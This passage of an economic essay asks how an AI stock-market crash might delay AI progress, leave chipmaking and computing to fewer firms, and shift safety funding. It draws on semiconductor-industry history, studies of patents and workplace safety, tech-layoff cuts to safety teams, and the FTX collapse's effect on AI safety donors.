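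Release dates can be misleading in the same way. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that predicted text almost as well as Claude Fable 5.2, which was still its strongest public model in early December. If a shock left the company without enough chips to serve customers, the public might mistake a late release for a delay in developing the technology.

### How long would a crash delay AI?

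If a fall in AI share prices led companies to stop placing new orders, their computing power would probably keep growing for a year or more, because they order chips and start building data centres well in advance. Companies that pay for chips out of profits from other businesses might not stop ordering at all. Some forecasters therefore expect a crash to make almost no difference. They add that governments might step in if private investors pulled out.

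A middle view is that a halving of AI share prices might delay AI that transforms the economy by a couple of years. This is a personal judgement, not the output of a model, but it is at the upper end of what the freeze calculation gives. A delay of that length would make sense if investment fell sharply and took some time to recover.

Others expect more delay. Historians and economists interviewed for Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* compared AI with railways and the dot-com boom. The article concludes that a crash would probably delay advanced AI, since hardly any published timetable allows for one. AI data centres may be useful for only three to five years, whereas the ducts that carry fibre-optic cable last for decades. If a company has equal numbers of chips aged one, two, three and four years, and retires each after its fourth year, it loses half its computing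 power by buying nothing for two years. To keep its computing power frozen at the same level, it would have to replace every chip that wears out. However, anyone with cash could buy chips very cheaply from bankrupt companies and do more research than before.

Forecasts of a lasting slowdown predict the longest delays. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, predicts that the computing power used to train AI will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Growth equal to that of the first six years or so after ChatGPT appeared would then take 20 to 25 years. The slowdown would matter only if AI has not reached some decisive level by then, and if newer training methods mostly bring out abilities that models already have. The pace of progress in 2026 makes both conditions less likely than they once looked.

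*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies limit research on new capabilities to 15 percent of their computing power from January 2027. It roughly estimates that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In its example of a typical company, such research uses 64 percent of computing power, so the limit would cut it by about three quarters. A crash would have to be very severe to cut research computing that deeply, especially since a company short of money could choose to protect its research and serve fewer customers.

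## Do economic shocks leave advanced computing to fewer companies and countries?

Far fewer companies can make the most advanced chips today than in 1999, and many of those that gave up did so during or soon after a slump. But the number also fell in good years, because each process generation cost more to develop than the one before. Slumps seem to have affected which companies left, and when, more than how many the market could support in the long run. They have also given some challengers an opening. Leadership in memory chips passed from American to Japanese and then to South Korean companies, even as the number of makers shrank.

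### Why large companies should gain

A small chipmaker has to spend about as much as a large one to develop a new process. Suppose this costs $1 billion a year, and one company sells $10 billion of chips while another sells $4 billion. Each keeps 30 percent of its sales before paying for research. A slump then cuts both companies' sales by a quarter.

| Billions of dollars | Large company | Small company |
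|---|---|---|
| Profit in a normal year | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 | 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 |
| Profit in the slump | 2.25 − 1.0 = 1.25 | 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 |

A small company that runs short of cash after an economic shock has to borrow, cut its research or leave the business. A large company with enough cash can carry on, and it may be able to buy the small one's factories and patents for much less than they cost, because other likely buyers are short of cash too.

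A small company with savings or rich owners can make up for its size because it can lose money for longer. A shock leaves the field to fewer companies permanently only if those that drop out also find it hard to return. A chipmaker that skips a generation of process technology loses experienced engineers and has to catch up with rivals already working on the next one.

### Intel leaves the memory business

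The American economy grew in 1985, but the chip industry slumped severely. Chipmakers had rushed to build factories after personal computers became popular in 1983, but computer sales then grew more slowly than they expected. World chip revenue fell from $26 billion to about $21.6 billion. Time reported late that year that American chipmakers had laid off about 64,000 people, or 19 percent of their workforce, in ten months. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) gives a lower figure of 54,000 jobs lost in 1985.

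Intel's sales fell by 16 percent and its profit almost disappeared. It closed plants and cut salaries but raised its research spending to $195 million, or 14.3 percent of sales, according to its annual report. It also stopped making DRAM, which it had pioneered in the early 1970s.

The main reason was poor manufacturing. In 1986, about 75 percent of the chips that Japanese factories made were good enough to sell, compared with 60 percent of similar chips in American factories. Suppose that a wafer costs $600 to process and holds 100 chips:

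- Japanese factory: $600 ÷ 75 = $8 for each working chip
- American factory: $600 ÷ 60 = $10 for each working chip

DRAM chips from different makers are largely interchangeable, so both factories have to accept the same price. At $9, the factory with lower costs makes a profit while the other loses money.

Intel was already losing money on DRAM before the slump, and by 1984 DRAM brought in only 5 percent of its sales. Lécuyer cites research by Robert Burgelman, who argued that Intel's middle managers had in effect chosen to leave the market in 1983 and 1984 by giving factory space to microprocessors. In November 1984, Gordon Moore and Andrew Grove, who ran the company, decided not to produce a new DRAM chip their engineers had just developed. A year later they announced that Intel would stop supplying DRAM altogether. Most other American makers also left the market in 1985, so the slump seems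 to have sped up a retreat that had other causes.

To gain market share, Japanese companies such as Hitachi and Toshiba kept producing as prices fell. They belonged to large groups whose many other businesses could cover losses for longer than a specialised chipmaker could. But the slump explains only part of their rise, because Japan's share of world chip sales had already grown from 26 percent in 1980 to 40 percent in 1984.

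Intel lost $200 million in 1986 and came close to bankruptcy. The slump pushed it to move its engineers from memory chips to microprocessors, which were more profitable, and to adopt Japanese manufacturing methods. By 1992 it was the world's largest chipmaker, though the slump had left the United States with fewer memory makers.

### Memory makers after 2001 and 2008

In the next two big slumps, the companies that left the DRAM market were Japanese and European. NEC and Hitachi had already merged their DRAM businesses in 1999 to form the company that became Elpida. After prices collapsed in 2001, Toshiba stopped making standard DRAM and sold its factory in Virginia to Micron, an American rival. Mitsubishi transferred its DRAM business to Elpida in 2003.

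South Korea's Hynix almost disappeared as well. Micron offered to buy its memory business in 2002, but the Hynix board refused and its creditors kept the company in business. It is now SK Hynix, one of the main suppliers of memory for AI chips. If lenders or governments are patient, a slump can therefore eliminate fewer companies than would be expected from their losses.

The German company Qimonda was the world's second-largest DRAM maker when it separated from Infineon in 2006. Its sales later fell from €3.61 billion to €1.79 billion in a year. In December 2008 it announced a €325 million rescue by the state of Saxony, a Portuguese lender and Infineon, but the deal failed, reportedly after Qimonda asked for another €300 million. It filed for insolvency on 23 January 2009. Less than two weeks later, its engineers showed the first working chips made with the new design that was supposed to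 save the company.

Qimonda was already in trouble when the financial crisis made new money hard to find. Memory makers had produced too many chips, and Qimonda had fallen behind its rivals because its older design was so difficult to manufacture.

Elpida survived the 2008 crisis with 140 billion yen in aid and loans from the Japanese government and banks. It went bankrupt in February 2012, owing 448 billion yen, after the price of a standard chip had fallen by 85 percent in a year. The strong yen and weak demand for personal computers contributed more to the bankruptcy than the 2008 crisis did, so the aid seems to have only delayed Elpida's failure. Micron bought the company in 2013 for 200 billion yen.

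Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now share the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, measures concentration by adding the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and three equal companies score about 3,333. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, so the market is more concentrated than an equal three-way split.

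Surviving has been profitable for Micron, which earned $86.8 billion on sales of $133.2 billion in its 2026 financial year. Profits that large give other companies a strong reason to enter the market, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT already has. It built on technology licensed from Qimonda, which failed in the crisis, so Qimonda's research helped create a new competitor.

### AMD gives up its factories

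AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, had borrowed heavily to buy a graphics-chip company in 2006 and could not easily afford new factories. In October 2008 it agreed to move its plants into a new company, later named GlobalFoundries, with money from the government of Abu Dhabi. BetaNews' *While AMD banks on Abu Dhabi* reported that the new company would build a $4.6 billion factory in Malta, New York. Intel was paying for its 32-nanometre factories with its own cash.

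At first the sale helped prevent concentration, because oil money kept a third large processor maker in business, alongside Intel and TSMC, through the worst of the crisis. GlobalFoundries also took over IBM's chip factories in a deal announced in 2014. IBM had lost $700 million on its two main plants in two years and paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them, according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The US Defense Department had relied on IBM for secure chips, and government auditors found no near-term alternative.

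In 2018, when the economy was growing and chip sales were at a record high, GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes because they had become too expensive. AMD had TSMC make its best chips instead and went on to take customers from Intel. AMD had survived the crisis as a chip designer, but fewer companies could now make the most advanced chips.

### Did slumps or rising costs do it?

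*Recession could be good for innovation*, published by techpartner.news, reports that 17 chip companies each spent more than $1 billion on research, factories and equipment in 2007, but only Samsung, TSMC and Intel did in 2009. This comparison is widely repeated but misleading. Texas Instruments spent about $1.5 billion on research alone in 2009, so the count probably covers only factories and equipment. Also, a company that cut its spending from $1.1 billion to $900 million would no longer be counted, even if it stayed in the business.

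A better measure is the number of companies that reached each process generation. The table gives this number for makers of logic chips, which process data instead of storing it, based on lists in WikiChip's *Technology Node*.

| Process generation | Approximate year | Companies | US economy since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nanometres | 1999 | 27 | |
| 90 nanometres | 2003 | 19 | Dot-com bust |
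| 65 nanometres | 2005 | 14 | Growth |
| 45 nanometres | 2007 | 14 | Growth |
| 32 or 28 nanometres | 2009–10 | 10 | Financial crisis |
| 22 or 20 nanometres | 2012 | 6 | Slow recovery |
| 14 nanometres | 2014 | 6 | Growth |
| 10 nanometres | 2016 | 3 | Growth |

The number fell by 24, by 12 in the two rows that include a slump and by 12 in the others. The early figures are a little too high because the lists include some companies that did not yet exist in 1999. For example, SkyWater took over a factory from Cypress in 2017, and WikiChip counts both companies.

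The timing of an exit also does not prove its cause. Texas Instruments announced in January 2007, before the crisis, that it would leave later processes to outside manufacturers, but it disappears from the list only at 32 nanometres. Fujitsu disappears at the same point, but it decided to rely on TSMC during the crisis. Some companies missing from the list in 2005 or 2012 may also have given up during the slump a few years earlier.

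Rising costs explain the overall direction better. Chip companies spent 7 to 8 percent of their sales on research around 1980, 10 to 12 percent in the early 1990s and 16.7 percent in 2012, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor R&D spending rises 7 percent*. In *The R&D Crisis redux* (2025), Hutcheson writes that the research cost of each generation has been growing by close to 30 percent. Suppose that a generation lasts two years and chip sales grow by 6 percent a year. Over five generations:

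- cost of developing a process: 1.3⁵ = 3.7 times as high
- chip sales: 1.06¹⁰ = 1.8 times as high

A market that could once fund research at ten companies could then fund it at only about five, even without a slump. Hutcheson thinks the industry escaped its earlier cost crisis through mergers and shared research, but he warns that this will be harder to repeat because few companies are left to merge. He expects research for a coming generation to cost $8 billion to $10 billion.

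The number of chip companies does not have to fall when the number of manufacturers does. A designer such as Nvidia can order its chips from TSMC without owning a factory, which makes it much cheaper to start a chip company. Concentration in manufacturing has therefore helped new companies compete in chip design, though they all depend on the same few suppliers.

### How challengers get in

Slumps can also help newcomers. Equipment is cheaper when established companies stop ordering it, and experienced engineers are easier to hire. A factory started during a slump may also open just as customers return.

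The clearest example comes from the flat-panel display industry, which has expensive factories and sharp cycles like those of the memory chip industry. *Strategy and the crystal cycle* (Mathews, 2005) found that companies had successfully entered the industry only during downturns, first from Japan, then from Korea and then from Taiwan. The pattern is strong, but it covers one young industry with only a few cycles, and it leaves out companies that tried to enter and failed.

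The Korean companies Samsung and Hyundai, whose chip business became Hynix, entered the market for DRAM memory chips in 1983, when demand was strong. The slump of 1985 therefore did not open the market to them. They survived it because they belonged to large industrial groups, and their willingness to keep building through losses helped them stay in the market. Samsung overtook its Japanese rivals in the early 1990s.

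Samsung's later growth depended more on factories than on research. After 2001, its chip sales grew by an average of 16 percent a year, its capital expenditure by 19 percent and its research spending by only 5 percent. As a result, research spending fell from 25 percent of sales in 2001 to 8 percent in 2010.

TSMC is a better example of a company that used a slump to catch up. Its founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive in June 2009 and reversed planned cuts. TSMC raised capital expenditure from about $1.9 billion in 2008 to $2.7 billion in 2009 and almost $6 billion in 2010. Its research spending dipped slightly in 2009, the only fall between 1998 and 2012. TSMC was already the largest contract manufacturer, but its processes were then behind Intel's and had moved ahead by the end of the 2010s.

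### SEMATECH

The Japanese advance of the 1980s also led American companies and their government to work together. In 1987, fourteen chip companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium partly modelled on Japan's VLSI project, to improve chip manufacturing. DARPA contributed $870 million over the following years, and the companies matched it. Like the Japanese companies, the members shared manufacturing research but still competed on products.

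SEMATECH soon put more of its effort into American makers of chipmaking equipment, which were losing to Japanese suppliers. Better machines could help every company that bought them, which was an advantage over paying each chipmaker separately. But some small chipmakers complained that the consortium mainly served large companies that could afford the membership fees, so a programme meant to keep a country in the industry may still favour its largest firms.

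American chipmakers had recovered by the early 1990s, but economists disagree about how much SEMATECH contributed. Lécuyer notes that some credit better manufacturing and government help, while others think the market moved towards products in which American companies were strong, especially microprocessors. The US government also pressed Japan into a 1986 trade agreement that set minimum prices for Japanese chips. Intel began its reforms two years before SEMATECH existed, so the consortium cannot explain the start of Intel's recovery.

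### Inventors in the Great Depression

The chip industry has too few companies for a good statistical test, so economists have looked at larger groups. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) uses American patents going back more than a century. Between 1910 and 1929, about 65 percent of patents went to independent inventors, who worked outside companies. Many raised money from wealthy people nearby, whom they often met through a local bank. If the bank failed, even inventors who had never borrowed from it could lose access to these investors.

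The study compared counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with counties in the same state where none did. Patenting by independent inventors followed a similar path in both groups before 1930, but afterwards it fell by 13 percent more in the counties with bank suspensions, and a gap remained for 70 years. Patents by new companies fell by 3.4 percent relative to other counties, while patents by large established companies rose by 6.4 percent.

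Inventors who had worked independently in the 1920s were more likely to invent for a company in the 1930s if they lived in a county with severe bank trouble. The patents that disappeared were mostly minor ones, since independent patents from these counties received about as many later citations in total as those from other counties.

This is the best evidence that a financial shock can move research into large companies for decades. But the effect was small compared with the national change. The independent share of patents fell from 65 percent before 1930 to 42 percent over the next two decades. If 65 of every 100 patents are independent and that number falls by 13 percent:

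- independent patents left: 65 × 0.87 = 56.6
- new share: 56.6 ÷ (56.6 + 35) = 62 percent

By this rough calculation, bank trouble accounts for about 3 of the 23 percentage points, not counting any harm the Depression did to all counties equally. Even so, most of the change probably had other causes, such as new technologies that needed larger teams and more money. The same seems true of chip manufacturing, where slumps sped up a change that rising costs had already begun.

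### Which start-ups miss out in a recession?

Howell and colleagues examined 2.68 million American patents from 1976 to 2017. Companies backed by venture capital normally accounted for 3.6 percent of all patents. In recessions, that share fell by 5.6 percent, to about 3.4 percent of the total.

The loss of important inventions was larger. A patent from an early-stage start-up normally has about a 3 percent chance of being among the most-cited 1 percent, but in a recession that drops to about 2 percent. Start-ups already at a late stage showed no decline.

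Investors chose safer companies, while individual start-ups did not seem to become less inventive. A revised version of the paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, traces the problem to early-stage investments in start-up hubs, where investors switched to less innovative companies that were closer to making a profit.

The start-ups that investors turn away in a recession may include some that would have become serious challengers to established companies. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) found that start-ups first funded in a boom were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reached the stock market were more valuable and had more patents than similar companies first funded in quieter times. Investors seem to fund riskier start-ups during booms, and a few of these become very successful.

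A recession could therefore increase concentration without putting any existing company out of business, by keeping challengers from getting their first investment. The effect would appear years later, when those challengers would otherwise have been competing. None of these studies measures how many companies eventually compete in an industry, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### AI laboratories since 2022

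The US central bank raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent by the middle of 2023. Start-ups in many fields struggled. Young AI companies also relied on outside funding, but investors hurried to put money into AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Several new laboratories opened in 2023, including xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. The number of frontier models that *Artificial Intelligence* counts rose from 30 in 2022 to 121 in 2023 and 168 in 2024, then levelled off at 164 in 2025. A single company can release many models, and not all of these were among the most advanced of their year. The figures show that AI development was busy, but they are weak evidence of how many companies could compete for the lead.

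High interest rates may still have affected who owned the leading laboratories. Hyperscalers could invest from their profits, while other investors had become more cautious. Microsoft put billions of dollars into OpenAI in 2023, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the founders and many of the staff of three smaller AI companies, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. Investment in AI was booming by then, so the rising cost of computing power explains these deals better than an economy-wide shortage of capital does.

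This looks more like GlobalFoundries' decision to stop developing leading-edge chips in 2018 than Qimonda's insolvency in 2009. The rise in interest rates is also a poor test of what a crash would do, because the AI boom hid most of its effect. In a crash centered on AI, laboratories that depend on investors would lose funding while their richest competitors could buy chips and hire researchers for less.

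All the laboratories also rely on a small number of suppliers. Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips provided over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A laboratory without its own chips can rent them, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that control over cloud services can then become another bottleneck. A new laboratory may find it easier to raise money than to get enough computing power.

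### Would an American crash help China?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could gain from a crash in American AI. Chinese developers get money from the state as well as private investors, and have concentrated on cheap, openly available models. After a crash, American companies might raise prices and turn to military contracts. That would give developing countries more reason to choose Chinese systems, and the more services they built on those systems, the harder it would be to switch back.

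In 1985, Japanese chipmakers accepted losses that many American companies could not, and they kept customers after prices recovered. A Chinese company with state support could do the same.

But Japan's chipmakers already had better factories than their American rivals, whereas China is behind in the most advanced chips. Huawei, its main AI chip designer, accounted for only about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia and TSMC, and a fall in share prices would not remove them. A crash could leave Nvidia with unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for permission to sell them to China. Chatham House thinks Washington might tighten the controls instead.

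Chatham House argued that language models were reaching a plateau, which would let cheaper Chinese models catch up, but progress sped up in 2026. If laboratories failed, American hyperscalers could also buy their chips and hire their staff, which would leave control with fewer companies inside the United States.

A crash could therefore help China win more users without giving it the most advanced models. Chatham House makes a reasonable case that China could gain users, especially in countries where price matters most. To build the most advanced models, China would need far more advanced chips, and whether it gets them depends more on export policy and its own factories than on the American stock market.

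## Do economic shocks change which safety work gets funded?

Nobody has published a long series of figures on safety spending in computing. Official statistics sort research by industry and type, so they don't distinguish a project to make software harder to attack from one to make it faster. Even the US government lacked a precise figure for its own spending. When the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee asked how much DARPA had invested in computer security research in 2004, the data it received put the amount between $40 million and $150 million, according to the committee's *Cyber Security* (2005).

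The evidence comes from a few cases in computing and from industries such as airlines, where accidents are easier to count. It suggests that economic shocks change which safety work gets funded, because different kinds of work depend on different funders. But in the best-known computing cases, a war, a takeover and a fraud seem to have mattered more than the state of the economy.

### Computer security after 2001

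American universities lost much of their military funding for computer science in the years after the dot-com bust. DARPA's total spending on computing research rose from $546 million in the 2001 budget year to $583 million in 2004, according to the Computing Research Policy Blog. Over the same period, the amount going to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39 to 21 percent of the total.

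IEEE Spectrum's *US defense dollars for computer science plunge* reports that university funding, including classified work and grants in which a university was a subcontractor, fell from $215 million to $161 million between 2002 and 2004. That is a fall of 25 percent, compared with 41 percent for direct, unclassified grants over the same period.

Funding for security research also shifted to shorter projects. DARPA had traditionally spent a large part of its budget on unclassified research that would take more than five years to prove useful. The advisers found that by 2004, little or none of its security funding went to such research. Other agencies did not make up for the lost funding.

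| Agency | Security research, 2004 | Long-term or university research |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $40–150 million | Little or no long-term work |
| National Security Agency | about $50 million | About 20% long-term, 6% at universities |
| Advanced Research and Development Activity (intelligence) | about $17 million | A third at universities |
| National Science Foundation | about $58 million | Mostly at universities |
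| Department of Homeland Security | $18 million | About $1.5 million long-term |

The advisers estimated that long-term civilian work made up 10 to 25 percent of all federal security research. They worried that this was too little, because short projects mostly patched existing systems. Most networks relied on a defended perimeter, so an attacker who tricked one employee into revealing a password could reach every machine inside. In a safer network, each component would keep checking the others, but nobody knew how to design large systems that way.

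Classified research could not easily help civilian users, since selling a product would expose how it worked. Most university researchers also lacked the security clearance to take part. Classification could also hurt the armed forces, because they bought much of their technology from commercial suppliers. Commercial companies provided more than 80 percent of the bandwidth that American forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

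The National Science Foundation could fund only a few of the researchers who wanted to do long-term work. Its main security programme received 390 proposals in 2004 and funded 32, or 8 percent, although reviewers thought at least 25 percent deserved support. The foundation's computing budget had doubled since 1999, so a general cut in civilian computing research did not cause the shortage.

### Was it the recession or the war?

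The 2001 recession is a poor explanation for DARPA's choices, because the agency was not short of money. Its whole budget grew from $2.7 billion in 2003 to almost $3 billion a year later. Harsha (2005), in *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus*, lists the five reasons that DARPA gave a Senate committee for the fall in university funding, and none of them was the economy:

- DARPA had moved from supercomputer research to building supercomputers.
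- It was funding much less unclassified security research.
- Congress had ended a surveillance programme that brought universities $11 million to $12 million a year.
- Research on intelligent software had reached the stage of putting it into use.
- Classified computing research had grown, and universities received none of that money.

War explains the secrecy around DARPA's cybersecurity research better than economic shocks do. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, argued that weapons increasingly communicated over networks, so an enemy could make them useless by taking down the network, according to Nextgov's *Keeping cybersecurity research quiet* (2004). A DARPA spokeswoman told Inside the Pentagon (2004) that weaknesses in military networks had become more sensitive as the armed forces came to depend on those networks.

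The attacks of September 2001 probably sped up this change by leading to two wars and larger defence budgets. But the armed forces were already connecting their weapons to networks, so some of the research would probably have become secret anyway. The attacks did not push every agency towards secrecy. The Department of Homeland Security, created in response to them, wanted to pass security research to companies quickly, although its research was still mostly short-term.

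The recession probably made DARPA's withdrawal more damaging. The agency gave universities less money partly because it relied more on corporate research, according to *DARPA COMES DOWN TO EARTH* (2005), an article on Military.com. But companies had just cut long-range research, and AT&T's cryptography group had almost disappeared. Security researchers who lost military grants therefore had fewer places to go. The advisers thought American universities had fewer than 250 active specialists in the field, so even a modest number of departures would have mattered.

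### Company safety teams in 2022–23

Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between early 2022 and March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Some worked on responsible-AI teams, which check products for problems such as bias. Others worked in trust and safety, writing and enforcing platforms' rules against abuse.

The cuts to AI ethics staff got a lot of attention but involved few people. *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns* (2023), a Financial Times report republished by the Italian website Creatori di Futuro, put the number in the dozens. Microsoft cut fewer than ten jobs, but they made up its entire ethics and society team. Meta dissolved a group of about 20 engineers and ethicists in September 2022, two months before its first mass layoff. Amazon's streaming service Twitch closed its ethical AI team and made every product team responsible for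 bias in its own work.

Whether these teams shrank more than other staff depends on who counts as ethics staff. Microsoft cut about 5 percent of its workforce and all of one ethics team, but it said it still had hundreds of people in its Office of Responsible AI. If 300 people remained there and the eliminated team had ten, Microsoft cut about 3 percent of its ethics staff, less than the company average.

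Counting staff can still miss an important loss. Microsoft kept the office that wrote its rules for AI but closed the team that had helped product designers apply them. Employees told Schiffer and Newton (2023, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*) that nobody else did this as their main job.

The evidence of unequal cuts is clearer at Google. Its Jigsaw unit, which builds tools for moderating online content, reportedly lost at least a third of its staff, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, cut about 6 percent of its workforce. The Jigsaw figure comes from *Tech layoffs shrink 'trust and safety' teams* (2023), an NBC News report republished by Recruiting News Network. According to the same report, job advertisements with "trust and safety" in the title fell by 70 percent in a year on the jobs site Indeed. Technology companies were hiring fewer people of every kind,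 so that drop does not show that they singled out safety.

The best figures are for Twitter, now called X, because Australian law let a regulator demand them. The table runs from October 2022, when Elon Musk bought the company, to May 2023. Its numbers come from the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* and Value the Markets' *X Corp. has slashed 30% of trust and safety staff*.

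| Twitter/X staff | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Everyone else in trust and safety | 3,676 | 2,743 | −25% |

The 80 percent cut to safety engineers came while the whole company was shrinking almost as fast. Another article in Fortune (2023) reports that about half of Twitter's 7,500 employees lost their jobs soon after the takeover. In April 2023, Musk told the BBC that about 1,500 remained. Safety engineers therefore seem to have lost their jobs at about the same rate as other employees, while the larger group that included contractors had a smaller share of job losses.

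X still became slower to respond to reports, taking 20 percent longer for public posts and 75 percent longer for private messages. The economy was only part of the reason for the cuts. Musk also wanted looser moderation, and his purchase of the company had left it with about $13 billion of debt.

A shortage of money explains Microsoft's decision even less well. The company closed its ethics team the same month it announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and the team's ten salaries would have made almost no difference to its budget. Andrew Strait, a former ethics researcher at Google DeepMind, thought companies were neglecting this work because they were competing to release products.

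### When companies run short of money, are they less safe?

Industries that have to report their accidents provide better evidence on how money affects safety. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned each workplace. Companies don't generally track their spending on safety, so the economists used injuries as a substitute. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference, injuries were 5.6 percent higher the next year.

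Dangerous companies might also be the kind that borrow a lot. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. For the 2008 credit crisis they used the timing of loan repayments, as Mezzanotti and Simcoe did for research. The exposed companies had to repay debt worth 5.8 percent of their assets, compared with 1.4 percent in the comparison group. Injuries at their workplaces rose by 0.0007 per thousand hours worked:

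0.0007 ÷ 0.0247 = 2.8 percent of the average injury rate

The two groups' cash differed by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, so the effect of a full standard deviation would be roughly three times as large. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate the larger effect at 11.9 percent, although the rounded numbers in their paper give about 9 percent. They also warn that the groups came from different industries and that their injury rates were already following different trends before the crisis.

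Two other tests gave similar results. The first used a 2004 tax break that let some companies bring foreign profits home cheaply, and the estimates imply that a standard deviation of extra cash reduced injuries by 8.7 percent. The second used the oil price and gave a figure of 8.4 percent. When oil became more expensive, injuries fell at factories and other workplaces that oil companies owned outside the oil business, although this test covered only 19 companies.

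Airlines show a similar pattern. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its accident rate was 7.4 percent lower the next year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

Rose also found the link between profits and safety when comparing each airline only with itself in other years, so it is unlikely that good management explains both. The link seemed strongest at small airlines, while profits had no clear effect on accidents at large ones. If AI companies are similar, an economic crash would harm safety more at a start-up than at Microsoft or Google.

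Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. An airline just short of its profit target may be more tempted to save on safety than one with no chance of reaching it.

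In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines increased when metal prices rose, although extra cash alone reduced injuries. Their explanation resembles the opportunity-cost argument about research. Suppose a mine earns $1,000 an hour and stops for two hours to repair a machine. The stop costs $2,000 in lost production, or $4,000 if the metal's price doubles. Higher prices therefore give managers more money for safety but also a stronger reason to keep the mine running.

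AI companies face the same conflict. A boom gives them more money for safety research but makes delaying a release more expensive. A crash would leave them less money for that research and make delays less expensive. Strait's account of the 2023 cuts fits the pressures of a boom better than those of a slump, even though the cuts happened during mass layoffs.

Companies may also have less reason to protect safety in AI than in mining or aviation. Workplace injuries cost employers money through higher wages, lost working time and insurance, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with more injuries were worth less. An AI system can harm people who have no dealings with its developer, so the developer may not bear the cost of that harm.

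### FTX and the wealth of donors

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed independent AI safety groups how much they relied on a few donors. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed a charity called the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. By September it had committed more than $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

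Groups that had already been paid could also lose the money, because a bankrupt company's lawyers can try to recover recent gifts. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

Other donors could not easily replace FTX. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, paused most new grants of this kind and then raised its standards in early 2023. Much of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, lost 64 percent of their value in 2022.

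Rising interest rates had helped bring down cryptocurrency prices that year, which exposed a shortfall in FTX's accounts. FTX had caused the shortfall by misusing its customers' deposits, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. An exchange that had not misused deposits might have survived the same fall in prices.

It is also hard to say how much AI safety research FTX's collapse prevented, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and concern about AI soon brought in new money. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a task force on advanced AI, part of which became its AI Safety Institute. Researchers who lost FTX grants would not necessarily have qualified for this money, because the government mainly wanted to test the leading models.

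### Who would stop paying after an AI crash?

AI companies pay for much of today's safety research themselves. Among outside donors, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving later in 2025) offered about $40 million for technical research over five months that year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another important donor. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI. Its main asset was its stake of about a quarter of OpenAI.

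These donors have more of their wealth in technology than an ordinary foundation would, and several are directly exposed to AI companies. Suppose that a foundation has $1 billion, with 60 percent in AI shares, and gives away 5 percent a year. In a crash, its AI shares lose half their value and its other investments lose a fifth:

- wealth left: $600 million × 0.5 + $400 million × 0.8 = $620 million
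- yearly giving: $50 million before, $31 million after
- new grants, if it has already promised $25 million: $25 million before, $6 million after

Giving falls by 38 percent, but money for new applicants falls by 76 percent. A foundation can avoid these cuts by spending a larger share of its wealth in a bad year, and donors who expect advanced AI soon have a good reason to do so. A stake in a private company may also be hard to sell after a crash, even if it is still worth a lot on paper.

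Some donors hold AI shares so that they will have more money if AI advances quickly, which is when they think safety research will be most urgent. If a crash reduced their grants but also delayed advanced AI, researchers would have more time to replace the lost funding. Critics object that someone who profits from AI companies may be reluctant to fund people who want to restrict them. Selling the shares would not fully protect safety groups from a crash, because donors' other investments would probably fall too.

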